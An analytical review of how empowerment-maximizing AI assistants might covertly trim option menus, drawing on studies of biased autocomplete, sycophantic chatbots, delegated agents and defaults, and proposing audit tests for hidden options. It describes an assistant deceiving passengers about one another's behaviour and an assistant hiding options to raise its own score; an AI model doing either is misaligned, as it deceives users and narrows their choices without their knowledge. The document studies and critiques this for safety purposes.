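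But the full list may be the wrong comparison. Without the assistant, she might have stood in a queue and heard about only two trains, which would have given her a 9% chance of getting what she wanted. The menu doubles that chance. Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty for recommender systems, where "no recommender" could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. They conclude that judgements of harm inevitably depend on values.

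*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds that small harms accumulate, as when people lose years to scrolling even though, on any one evening, it only keeps them from doing a load of laundry. Small losses from shortened menus could add up in the same way.

Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for one's own reasons. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy needs evidence for it. The traveller may be an example, since she thinks clearly about six trips and picks the one she likes best. She loses the option of the night bus, and we can measure that loss without deciding whether she has become less autonomous.

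On balance, the empowerment menu resembles manipulation in how it sets the list's length, but not in how it selects the contents. The assistant systematically and covertly shortens the list because of how the traveller makes decisions, but doesn't steer her toward any particular option. Whether this counts as manipulation depends mainly on how much intent manipulation requires. Philosophers have proposed that manipulation needs no intent, that algorithms manipulate only in a looser sense, or that an algorithm manipulates if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it.

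*Manipulation and the AI Act* lists several places to look for intent in an AI system, including its designers, the product and the user. It also suggests relying on foreseeable effects, as negligence law does, and this proposal gives the clearest answer here. A designer who has read Proposition 7 can foresee that the assistant will shorten lists. If that designer provides no way past the menu, the designer is careless, however we judge the program.

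### The argument that some arrangement is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges by arguing that people who design choices can't avoid influencing them, so they may as well use that influence to help. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a doctor has to mention either survival or death first. A designer could defend the assistant the same way, since it has to show the traveller something.

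The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse bumping the rival off the train.

Unlike Jones, who wants to harm his rival, the assistant has nothing against the night bus. It would be closer to a Jones who wears an enormous backpack because it is comfortable, knows that it will push someone off the train, and doesn't care whom. This Jones is less wicked than the original, but he can't defend himself by saying that people get pushed in crowds, because he could have taken the backpack off.

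Thaler and Sunstein's argument does establish that a menu isn't objectionable merely because it influences people, since every timetable does that too. It also establishes that someone has to choose the order of the options, so designers need a reason for the order they choose and can't defend it by saying they didn't interfere.

But the argument doesn't show that the assistant has to hide options. It must put one of twenty options first, but it can still list them all. Even a voice assistant that reads out only six can add that there are fourteen more. The argument also gives no reason to prefer one arrangement over another, so it can't justify choosing a menu by a score that is the same for six seats on one train as for six different journeys.

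No assistant can list every option. Even the list of twenty left some out, since the traveller could also hitchhike or buy a bicycle. This excuses omitting options that were never in the assistant's model, but the fourteen missing options were in its model, and it left them out because that raised the score.

### Early warnings about changed behaviour and false beliefs

When Du and colleagues submitted *AvE* to the 2020 NeurIPS conference, one reviewer strongly supported the work but noted that its statement on broader impact didn't mention that an assistant's actions can change how the human behaves. The reviewer suggested that an overly aggressive assistant, with too much weight on empowerment, "could lead to human manipulation", but didn't claim to have seen this in the results. The reviewer also wondered how watching the copilot take over and crash the lander had affected participants'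 later play, and later wrote that the rebuttal hadn't addressed these concerns.

Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might influence people more directly, by giving them false beliefs about one another's behaviour when true beliefs would make goals harder to attain. This could happen when people who predict one another correctly all end up worse off than they need to be. They present this as a hypothesis, without a proof or an experiment.

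In an invented example, five stranded passengers can all take the night bus if at least one of them phones the driver. Each minds phoning half as much as missing the bus, so each would rather someone else did it. If all five think alike and predict one another correctly, each phones about 16% of the time, and there is a 42% chance that nobody does. If the assistant tells each passenger that the other four won't phone, all five phone, and the chance of catching the bus rises from 58% to 100%.

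Here the gain depends on the passengers' false beliefs about one another, whereas the empowerment menu would score just as well if the traveller knew about the missing options but couldn't reach them. Telling the passengers something false to make them phone is manipulation under both Noggle's account and Susser and colleagues' account. Carroll and colleagues would also call it deception, since the assistant's own model contradicts what it tells the passengers.

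Heitzig and Potham, however, say it isn't clear whether to regard such effects as undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as measured by the paper's objective. The passengers do get home, but four of them made an unnecessary call. If they talk about it on the bus, they will have reason to doubt the assistant the next time it tells them what other people will do.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest penalizing the assistant for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what its own model predicts. Without such a penalty, a false belief lowers the score only if it makes people less likely to attain their goals. The penalty wouldn't help the traveller, because her false belief is about the list, not other people.

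## Whether people look beyond the options they are offered

The traveller loses the night bus only if she doesn't look beyond the short menu. Take the menu of six with β = 2, and suppose a button reveals the other fourteen options. She picks correctly 60% of the time from six options and 36% of the time from fourteen. Suppose also that she presses the button only when the option she wants is missing. On average, the menu leaves her worse off than the full list if she presses the button in fewer than 40% of those cases, and better off if she presses it in more.

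Nobody appears to have measured what share of people look beyond the options they are offered when an assistant trims the menu. Researchers have studied people who write with AI suggestions, take a chatbot's advice, hand their choices to an agent or face a default. None of the assistants in these studies was trained to maximize empowerment, so the results are evidence about how people respond to a limited set of options, but not about whether an empowerment-maximizing assistant would limit the options.

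### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other, even if the writer had already started arguing the opposite.

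*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to share its opinion in a survey afterwards. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, which is now several generations old, and deliberately made the assistant much more opinionated than ordinary autocomplete to find out whether such an effect was possible. The size of the effect is therefore weak evidence of how much current products shift opinions.

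In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect arises. They had 19 people write on the same question with a similar assistant, also based on GPT-3, then interviewed them while replaying the session. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their statistics are not an independent replication of it.

Most of the 19 accepted a suggestion if they agreed with it, or at least couldn't fault it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said that misinformation and hate speech wouldn't have come to mind without the assistant. They felt in full control because they could reject or rewrite anything, but Bhat and colleagues point out that they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

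Two participants who disagreed with the assistant's suggestions wrote rebuttals, so they still wrote about the topics it had raised. One trained writer began typing so fast that no suggestions could appear.

Bhat and colleagues sorted the text from the 1,291 sessions into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of what the critical assistant suggested and 14.5% of what its users wrote. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97. If 10% of people would otherwise mention a topic, that would raise the share to about 31%. In the text that people typed themselves, seeing a suggestion still multiplied the odds by 1.65, which would raise 10% to about 15%.

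These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the person had just written. Someone who started a sentence about addiction was likely to see a suggestion about addiction and would have finished the sentence anyway. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal. Comparing the groups gives better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. Users of the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and users of the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

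The writers could have pursued any other idea just by continuing to type, but many still followed the assistant's topics. The stranded traveller is in a worse position, because even if she thinks of taking a bus, she still has to book one. But she also has more at stake, since she has to live with her choice overnight, while the writers were only writing a short post for a study.

### Warnings before and after

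Some of the same researchers later tested whether a warning helps. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an assistant that favoured one side. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, was published in Science Advances in March 2026.

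The participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them didn't notice its bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and also occurred in people who accepted none of the suggested text. If that is right, being free to reject a suggestion protects people's opinions less than it seems to.

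The study warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and explained it to others afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American. The paper, as quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, says more cautiously that the messages "failed to significantly reduce" the shift, which leaves room for a reduction too small for the experiment to detect. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that the result surprised the researchers.

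One explanation is that people persuade themselves when they write an argument out. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. If so, the effect would be stronger in writing than in choosing from a list, since the traveller can book the train without arguing for it.

A warning might also fail simply because a person who knows that the assistant leans one way still has to think of what a neutral assistant would have suggested. Similarly, a traveller told that the menu shows 6 of 20 options would have to think of the other 14 herself, unless the message also gave her a way to see them.

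Williams-Ceci and colleagues built assistants that always favoured one side, much as a menu sorted by commission favours the tickets that pay the most. An empowerment-maximizing assistant that picks six options at random wouldn't push all travellers the same way. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the worry that people stay within a selection than for the worry that such an assistant would change what they believe.

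### Where people override the assistant

People don't follow every suggestion. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) had 414 people write short stories, some with single-word predictions like those on a phone keyboard. The predictions for each story either followed gender stereotypes or went against them, for example by suggesting "she" for a president.

In some scenarios, predictions that went against stereotypes led to significantly more anti-stereotypical stories. But writers overrode these predictions much more often than stereotypical ones. Even when every prediction went against the stereotype, Baumler and Daumé found no scenario in which most of the stories with a clear leaning went against it.

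This is good evidence that people look beyond an assistant's suggestions when they already have something in mind, but it is less clear that they do so to get what they want. A writer who makes the president a man may have decided on it, or may have written what came first, like the commuter in an earlier example who takes the train every morning without checking. A strong habit can lead someone to ignore a suggestion just as a strong preference can. Single-word suggestions also leave people more room than whole sentences do, and Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions influenced people's opinions more.

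Whether people look beyond the options they are offered may also depend on when they see them. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and only then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer in 32.7% of trials when the system disagreed, compared with 0.3% when it agreed, so they kept their own answer in about two thirds of disagreements. The programmers who tried Empower had also started on their own, and they too turned down most suggestions.

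By contrast, the suggestions in the co-writing experiments appeared within a second or two after the writer paused, often before they had settled on an idea. It seems plausible that people who decide first are harder to steer, and a traveller whose flight has just been cancelled probably hasn't decided anything when she opens the app. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and none compared deciding before seeing the options with deciding afterward on the same task.

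### Advice that favours one side

An assistant can also select arguments rather than options. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied chatbots that tend to agree with their users. About 1,500 people each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much of $3 to give to a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

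The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the points it raised in an average conversation did so. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

Instead, the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, they ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot shrank that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. When Conlon and Schwardmann then told the chatbot to be more supportive, 77% of its points favoured the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chat.

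| | Standard chatbot | More supportive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supports the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of points that support the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between the two groups | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (not significant) |

Conlon and Schwardmann think the standard chatbot helped because it also mentioned things people had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The effect was similar for moral and practical decisions, and for simple and complex ones. The chatbot seemed to move people's answers further apart in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, and with 30 tasks one such result could easily be chance.

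This is the best evidence here against the idea that people simply follow a skewed selection. Even a biased selection can broaden someone's view if it contains something new to them. But whatever the chatbot said, the participants could still see the full range of choices and give the stranger any part of the $3.

A trimmed menu is a more extreme selection, because it contains nothing in favour of the missing options. Across tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann found that each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with a shift of 0.011 standard deviations towards polarization. If that trend continued beyond their data, a chatbot that raised only supporting arguments would push the two groups about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than no chatbot. This extrapolation deserves little confidence, given how many experts were wrong about the original experiment.

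### Letting an agent choose

A person who delegates a choice doesn't look at the options at all. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compared what people chose with what AI agents chose for them. It measured how distinctive the choices were (how unpopular with other people) and how varied the choices for each person were.

Their first study used old Facebook data from 1,000 people. For each person, GPT-4o repeatedly picked one of two pages that the person already followed. A generic agent was given no information about the person, and a personalized one was given their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary based on their posts. Since the person had chosen both pages, the agent couldn't pick anything they disliked. Even so, both agents tended to pick the more popular page.

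In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150, and agents chose from the same catalogues. The personalized agent used a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows the difference between each agent's choices and people's choices, in standard deviations. A negative number means the agent's choices were less distinctive or less varied. "Variety of topics" is how evenly the choices spread over categories. "Variety of character" is a broader measure, based on the personalities of a page's followers in the first study and on how much the items differed from one another in the second.

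| Agent and study | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics | Variety of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, Facebook pages | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Personalized, Facebook pages | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Generic, catalogues | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalized, catalogues | +0.74 | no difference | −0.18 |

Agents don't always make people's choices more alike. The generic agent did in both studies, but in the second one the personalized agent picked less popular items than people picked for themselves. It tended instead to reduce the variety within one person's choices. Picking items one at a time narrowed the agents' choices further, and so did relying on what the person had already chosen in the same catalogue.

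That combination resembles the compromise in which an assistant gives more weight to the goals it considers likely. If it learns from a person's earlier picks and then selects the most likely options, it may drop the unusual choices she occasionally makes. This is an analogy, because the agents in the study chose items outright and didn't compute anyone's power. Matz and colleagues also found that agents mostly didn't make unusual selections for people with unusual tastes. The agents did better when they knew what the person had chosen in the same catalogue.

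In the second study, however, the order in which people saw the items made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. Before letting the agents choose, Matz and colleagues showed each person the 150 items in one of three orders: random, generally best according to ChatGPT, or tailored to that person by ChatGPT. People could see every item and had to choose at least ten, and they apparently browsed past whatever came first.

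For the traveller, this suggests that an assistant can put the six options it ranks highest at the top of a list of twenty without doing much harm. The evidence is limited because a popular item can replace an equally popular one without changing either measure, and choosing films for a watchlist is less urgent than finding a way home. Matz and colleagues also didn't let people correct the agents' selections, so their studies don't show how many people would have accepted them.

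### Defaults and groups

Studies of defaults measure something narrower, how often people keep an option that someone else has preselected. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants in total. On average, preselecting an option made people more likely to end up with it, with an effect size of 0.68 standard deviations. Results varied widely, and in two studies preselecting an option made people less likely to end up with it. Defaults had a larger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as what they already had.

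By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.68 standard deviations multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no choice by about 3.4. The earlier refund and voucher example assumed a larger effect, with preselecting the voucher shifting the traveller's starting distribution to 90:10. If the factor of 3.4 compares preselecting one option with preselecting the other, the shift is only to about 65:35. With β = 1, a traveller who wants the refund then gets it 59% of the time, compared with 73% without a default and 23% in the earlier example.

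Even this may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. A dispute in 2022 showed how much that can matter. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Nudges that changed the structure of a choice, such as defaults, worked better than those that only gave information. Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias but judged it moderate.

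Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for publication bias. In their reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, they estimated an effect of 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14.

An average close to zero can hide a strong effect of some defaults, because the studies covered everything from cafeteria layouts to reminder letters. A correction of this kind also depends on assumptions about which results went unpublished. But the dispute is a good reason not to assume that a default in a travel app would have an effect of 0.68. A designer would have to measure the effect on actual travellers.

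Grouping options can influence what people choose without preselecting or removing any of them. When people divide money among several uses or pick several items at once, they tend to spread their choices evenly over whatever groups they see. Psychologists call this partition dependence, and Fox, Ratner and Lieb demonstrated it in 2005 in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*.

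Suppose an airline gives the traveller 120 euros to divide among "Food", "Hotel" and "Transport". If she splits it evenly, 40 euros go to transport. If the form lists "Food", "Hotel", "Train", "Bus" and "Taxi" instead, an even split puts 72 euros into transport. People also consider what they need, so the shift would usually be smaller.

The experiments concern how people spread several choices across options, but the traveller makes only one trip. Grouping could still affect her choice if she picks a group first and then an option within it. If she is so tired that she picks at random, the night bus has a 5% chance in a plain list of twenty options, but a 33% chance if it is the only entry in one of three groups. An assistant that groups the options could therefore influence her choice even if it shows all of them.

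### Disempowerment in real conversations

Most of this evidence comes from paid participants who did what researchers asked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none,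 mild, moderate or severe.

More than 95% of the ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's rating. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, because a program that always gave a rating of "mild" would fail to meet it only in severe cases.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the chatbot might distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development.

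Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the chatbot had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret something don't always come back to tell the chatbot.

Some of these conversations closely resemble the use of macros. When users risked acting against their values, the chatbot most often wrote complete scripts. Scripts for romantic messages could include the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Many users sent the text unchanged and came back for the next instruction. They pushed back fairly rarely, though more often than users who asked the chatbot for moral verdicts. So some people don't look beyond what an assistant gives them, even when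 the matter is personal. We can't estimate from this how common such people are, because Sharma and colleagues drew these patterns only from conversations they had already flagged.

User ratings might not reveal the problem. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, participants rated the more supportive chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. People who seek out a chatbot's support may value it more than people who get it as part of a study.

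However, little can be learned about trimmed menus from the low rates. Sharma and colleagues looked for delegated decisions that involve a person's values. Their scheme counts help with low-stakes tasks as harmless, and booking a train would usually be such a task. A transcript also contains only what the assistant showed, so a rater who reads about six trips cannot know that there were twenty.

Their definition also differs from empowerment in that it concerns how well a person understands and acts within her situation, not how many options the situation gives her, so even a prisoner can be situationally empowered. If the traveller sees six options under the heading "Your options" and believes there are no others, she is disempowered because her belief is false. If the heading is "6 of 20 options" but she can't open the rest, she may not be disempowered, even though she has lost the same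 fourteen trips.

For a similar reason, Sharma and colleagues don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment in itself. Their example is a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, so she can still find out where she is and go where she wants. They make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on their values.

Whether the exception covers the traveller depends on how many connections her assistant shows her. If it always shows her all of them, she can forget how to read a timetable without losing anything that matters by this definition. But if it shows her only six and leaves out the night bus, she would need to read the timetable to find out about it.

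## Detecting options that have been hidden

If the traveller never learns about the night bus, she can't complain that the assistant left it out, and her rating of the assistant depends only on what she saw.

### Why approval doesn't reveal a missing option

The company's records can even improve while the service gets worse. With β = 2, 72% of travellers who see all twenty options pass over the one they wanted. With a random menu of six, that figure falls to 12%, mainly because 70% of travellers never see the option they wanted. If people cancel only when they realize they passed over something better, cancellations drop by about five sixths, but the share of travellers who get what they want also falls, from 28% to 18%.

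Acceptance rates have a similar flaw, because a traveller who has to get home will probably accept one of the six trips, whichever six they are. Her sense of control doesn't help detect hidden options either, since people who wrote with an opinionated assistant felt fully in control while it chose many of their topics.

A company could replace users' ratings with those of a preference model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained explicitly to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it still sometimes gave a higher rating to the answer with more potential to disempower the user. Their test didn't involve menus, but a preference model's input, like the traveller's information, includes only the options on the screen.

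A test for hidden options needs information that isn't on the screen. At least four kinds of test are possible, and each misses some ways of hiding options.

### Computing empowerment twice

An auditor can score a change once with the measure the assistant maximizes, which is computed for a capacity-limited person, and again with channel capacity over primitive actions, which counts everything the traveller could do if she never made a mistake. If the first score rises while the second falls, the assistant may have made her choice easier by removing options.

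The table applies this to changes from earlier examples, with ζ = 2 and, except in the row on defaults, β = 2.

| Change | Score for the capacity-limited person | Score over primitive actions | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut twenty options to six | 0.65 → 1.09 bits | 4.3 → 2.6 bits | Yes |
| Keep one option from each of five groups of near-identical ones | 0.65 → 1.07 bits | 4.3 → 2.3 bits | Yes |
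| Sort the list, raising β to 2.22 | 0.65 → 1.09 bits | 4.3 → 4.3 bits | No |
| Preselect one option of twenty (β = 1) | −1.67 → −0.11 bits | 4.3 → 4.3 bits | No |
| Swap six random options for the six that pay the most | 1.09 → 1.09 bits | 2.6 → 2.6 bits | No |

The test would also flag the assistant that substituted three macros for a booking form with 32 outcomes. It rightly does not flag sorting, but it misses the default and the commissions because neither changes the number of options.

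The second row is a false alarm if the options in each group are interchangeable to the traveller, because the cut then leaves her no worse off. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) suggests that such alarms could be common. It models a person who can properly evaluate only a certain number of options. Beyond that number, the person can't tell the options apart, and the effective information in the choice starts to fall. If people are like this, a designer who honestly shortens a list to what they can handle will raise the first score and lower the second. A warning is a reason to check whether the traveller can still reach the missing options, and whether she gets what she wants more or less often.

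Unreliable options can cause another kind of false alarm. Suppose the assistant replaces three standby tickets, each of which works 80% of the time, with two confirmed seats. Even for someone who never errs, goal-counting power rises from 0.97 bits to 1, while channel capacity falls from 1.27 bits to 1. Heitzig and Potham provide a correction, which subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the person has acted:

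corrected capacity = max over p(a) of [ I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) · H(S|A) ]

The correction raises the figure from 0.55 bits to 1 bit, so the warning disappears. Whether the warning should disappear depends on how much the third ticket mattered, but the correction at least stops the auditor from mistaking bad luck for human error.

Both scores come from a model of the world. If the assistant's model leaves out the night bus, or treats it as the same as the morning bus, neither score changes when the night bus disappears from the menu. An auditor who uses the assistant's model for this test can't find such mistakes. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough, independent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) of their whole approach, including the model's training, its level of detail and the choice of goals.

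### Separating the person's goal from the menu

The next test is whether the outcome depends on what people want or on the menu they are given. The more the menu determines where people end up, the less we can learn about their goals from the outcome.

In an invented example, a person is equally likely to want any of four outcomes, and an assistant shows her two of them at random. She takes the one she wants if it is on the menu, and otherwise picks one at random. She has 1 bit of choice within the menu, since she can take either option.

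Across many trials all four outcomes are equally common, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. If we know her goal, the outcome matches it half the time and each of the other three has a chance of one sixth, which leaves 1.79 bits of uncertainty. The outcome therefore gives only 0.21 bits of information about her goal.

Suppose we also learn which two options she saw. If one of them was her goal, we know the outcome, and if not, she was equally likely to pick either. On average 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the outcome carries 1.29 bits about the menu given the goal, about six times as much as it carries about the goal.

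| | Two options, drawn at random each time | The same two options every time | All four options, right half the time | All four options, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the goal | 0.21 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.21 bits | 2 bits |
| Information about the menu, given the goal | 1.29 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance of getting what she wants | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The first and third columns show why an auditor needs both figures. A person who sees every option but errs half the time (a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1.1) gives exactly as much information about her goal as one who never errs but sees a random half of the options. Only the second figure differs between these two cases. It also stays at zero if the menu varies but always includes her goal, because she then ends up in the same place whatever else the assistant shows her.

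The second column is the main weakness. If an assistant always hides the same two options, the second figure stays at zero, because a menu that never changes can't explain any differences between outcomes. The first figure is 0.5 bits instead of 2, but someone who sees all four options and picks correctly 65% of the time produces about the same number. Someone has to vary the menu to detect hiding that never changes.

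The test also requires the auditor to know people's goals. Researchers could ask people their goals before showing them the menu, or pay participants to pursue an assigned goal, but an ordinary travel app has no record of what its users wanted. The auditor also has to decide which outcomes count as different. If the menu varies only in which seats it shows on one train, the outcome carries a lot of information about the menu, even though the traveller may not care where she sits.

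### Inserting omitted options at random

The simplest way to vary the menu is to add one of the missing options at random and see how often people take it. Suppose the assistant usually shows six of twenty options, and the company sometimes adds a seventh from the other fourteen.

The raw number of people who switch to the new option is a poor measure of how many wanted it. If travellers are equally likely to want any of the twenty options and β = 2, one in seven takes the added option, the same share as if everyone picked at random. Only about a fifth of those who take it want it. Most of the rest want an option that is still missing and settle for the added one.

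A left-out option is easier to detect if many people want it. If 30% of travellers want the night bus, and the rest are spread evenly over the other nineteen options, 25% take the bus when the company adds it. An auditor would need about 100 travellers to see the bus option to be reasonably confident that this result wasn't chance, or about 1,400 to test all fourteen options equally well. These figures would probably never reveal an option that matters a great deal to one person in a hundred. The auditor could also ask those who took an added option whether they had wanted it from the start.

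Adding a seventh option to a menu of six barely lowers the assistant's own score. The drop is less than 0.002 bits, because the best menu length in the formula is 6.4. The traveller is affected slightly more. If the option she wants was already on the menu, her chance of picking it falls from 60% to 55%. Replacing one of the six options would keep the menu short, but would take away somebody's choice for the sake of the trial.

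The company must also be able to offer the added option responsibly. A random draw might produce a sold-out train or a connection that strands people overnight. A company that runs such trials is experimenting on its customers, so it should tell them.

### Inferring what people saw from prices

Economists can estimate which options people considered, known as the consideration set, without running trials of this kind. *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) starts from a symmetry in standard models of choice. If people consider every product, a $1 rise in the price of A should move as many customers to B as a $1 rise in the price of B moves to A. If some customers don't see B, the two numbers can differ.

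Their simplest case has a default. People keep their current plan without looking at the others, unless its price rises enough to "wake" them. If μ is the share of people who look at everything, then

growth rate of μ as p₀ rises = (1/s_B) · (∂s_B/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p_B)

where s₀ and s_B are the shares who choose the default and plan B, and p₀ and p_B are the prices. Suppose plan B has 10% of customers. A $1 rise in the default's price adds 0.5 percentage points to B's share, but a $1 rise in B's price adds only 0.2 points to the default's. The difference of 0.3 points, divided by 10%, means that a $1 rise in the default's price increases the number of people who look around by 3%. Getting from these changes to the actual number takes a further assumption, for example that everyone looks around once the default becomes extremely expensive.

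Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a version of the method in an experiment where they knew what people had seen. They had 149 Yale students each make 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random subset of ten goods at random prices, and expensive goods were more likely to appear. The researchers then tried to estimate from the choices alone how likely each good had been to appear.

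A standard model that assumed students had seen all ten goods estimated their sensitivity to price at 0.054, less than a third of the true value of 0.173. Expensive goods sold well because they appeared often, which made students seem less sensitive to price than they were. The new method estimated 0.157 or 0.196, depending on the statistical technique. It also estimated the effect of price on a good's chance of appearing at about 0.13 or 0.14, compared with a true value of 0.15.

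This method could help detect a commission menu. If commissions rise with price, expensive trips will appear more often, as expensive goods did in the experiment. But Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that there is no asymmetry when consideration doesn't depend on the products' features. If an assistant hides fourteen options at random, or always hides the same fourteen whatever they cost, prices can't be used to detect it. The method is therefore better suited to detecting curation driven by commissions than the kind expected from an assistant that maximizes goal-counting power.

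The method also can't identify who narrowed the choice. Its application to American prescription drug insurance, where more than 90% of returning customers keep their plan, showed a high degree of inattention. In an app, the same pattern could mean that the traveller didn't scroll down or that the assistant didn't show her any other options.

### Auditing from outside

An outsider without access to the assistant's model, logs or users can ask it the same question many times and compare the answers with a list from another source. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with shopping advice in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They listed the main competing brands in five categories from market research and added some from trial runs. They then asked each of six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 40 times per category to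 name up to five brands.

Several well-known brands never appeared, including L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets, Braun and Philips for coffee makers, and Craftsman and Black+Decker for cordless drills. Each list had room for only five names, and every drill list named the same five brands, though not always in the same order. Comparing the lists with each other would not have revealed this constant curation, but Malthouse and colleagues could see it because their own list included Craftsman.

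They then tested whether the models could name the missing brands at all. They first described realistic shoppers, such as a weekend hobbyist who needs a drill for home projects, and then tried wording from the brands' own marketing, which few shoppers would use.

| Share of lists that include the brand | Category only | Realistic shopper | Brand's own marketing language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftsman (drills) | 0% | 35.4% | 81.3% |
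| L.L.Bean (hiking jackets) | 0% | 5.4% | 88.5% |

So the models had some knowledge of both brands but rarely used it unless the question pointed towards those brands. An auditor could similarly test a travel assistant's knowledge of the night bus by asking for an overnight trip by road.

The study doesn't show that the models hid anything. As far as it reports, nobody trained them to maximize empowerment, and a list of five has to leave some brands out. Malthouse and colleagues didn't test whether shoppers would have preferred Craftsman, and they tried the marketing language on only two brands. A brand that never appears in 40 runs could still have up to a 7% chance of appearing in each run. The models also had no web search or chat history, which many shoppers' assistants would have.

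An audit can be more exact when the shop has a fixed catalogue. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built software that changes a web page before an AI agent sees it. They used it to study how 17 models choose between two products when one has a label such as "best seller". An auditor could use such software to add a night bus to a page, confirm that the assistant opened the page, and check whether it tells the traveller about the bus. The study didn't test what agents leave out when they report back to a person.

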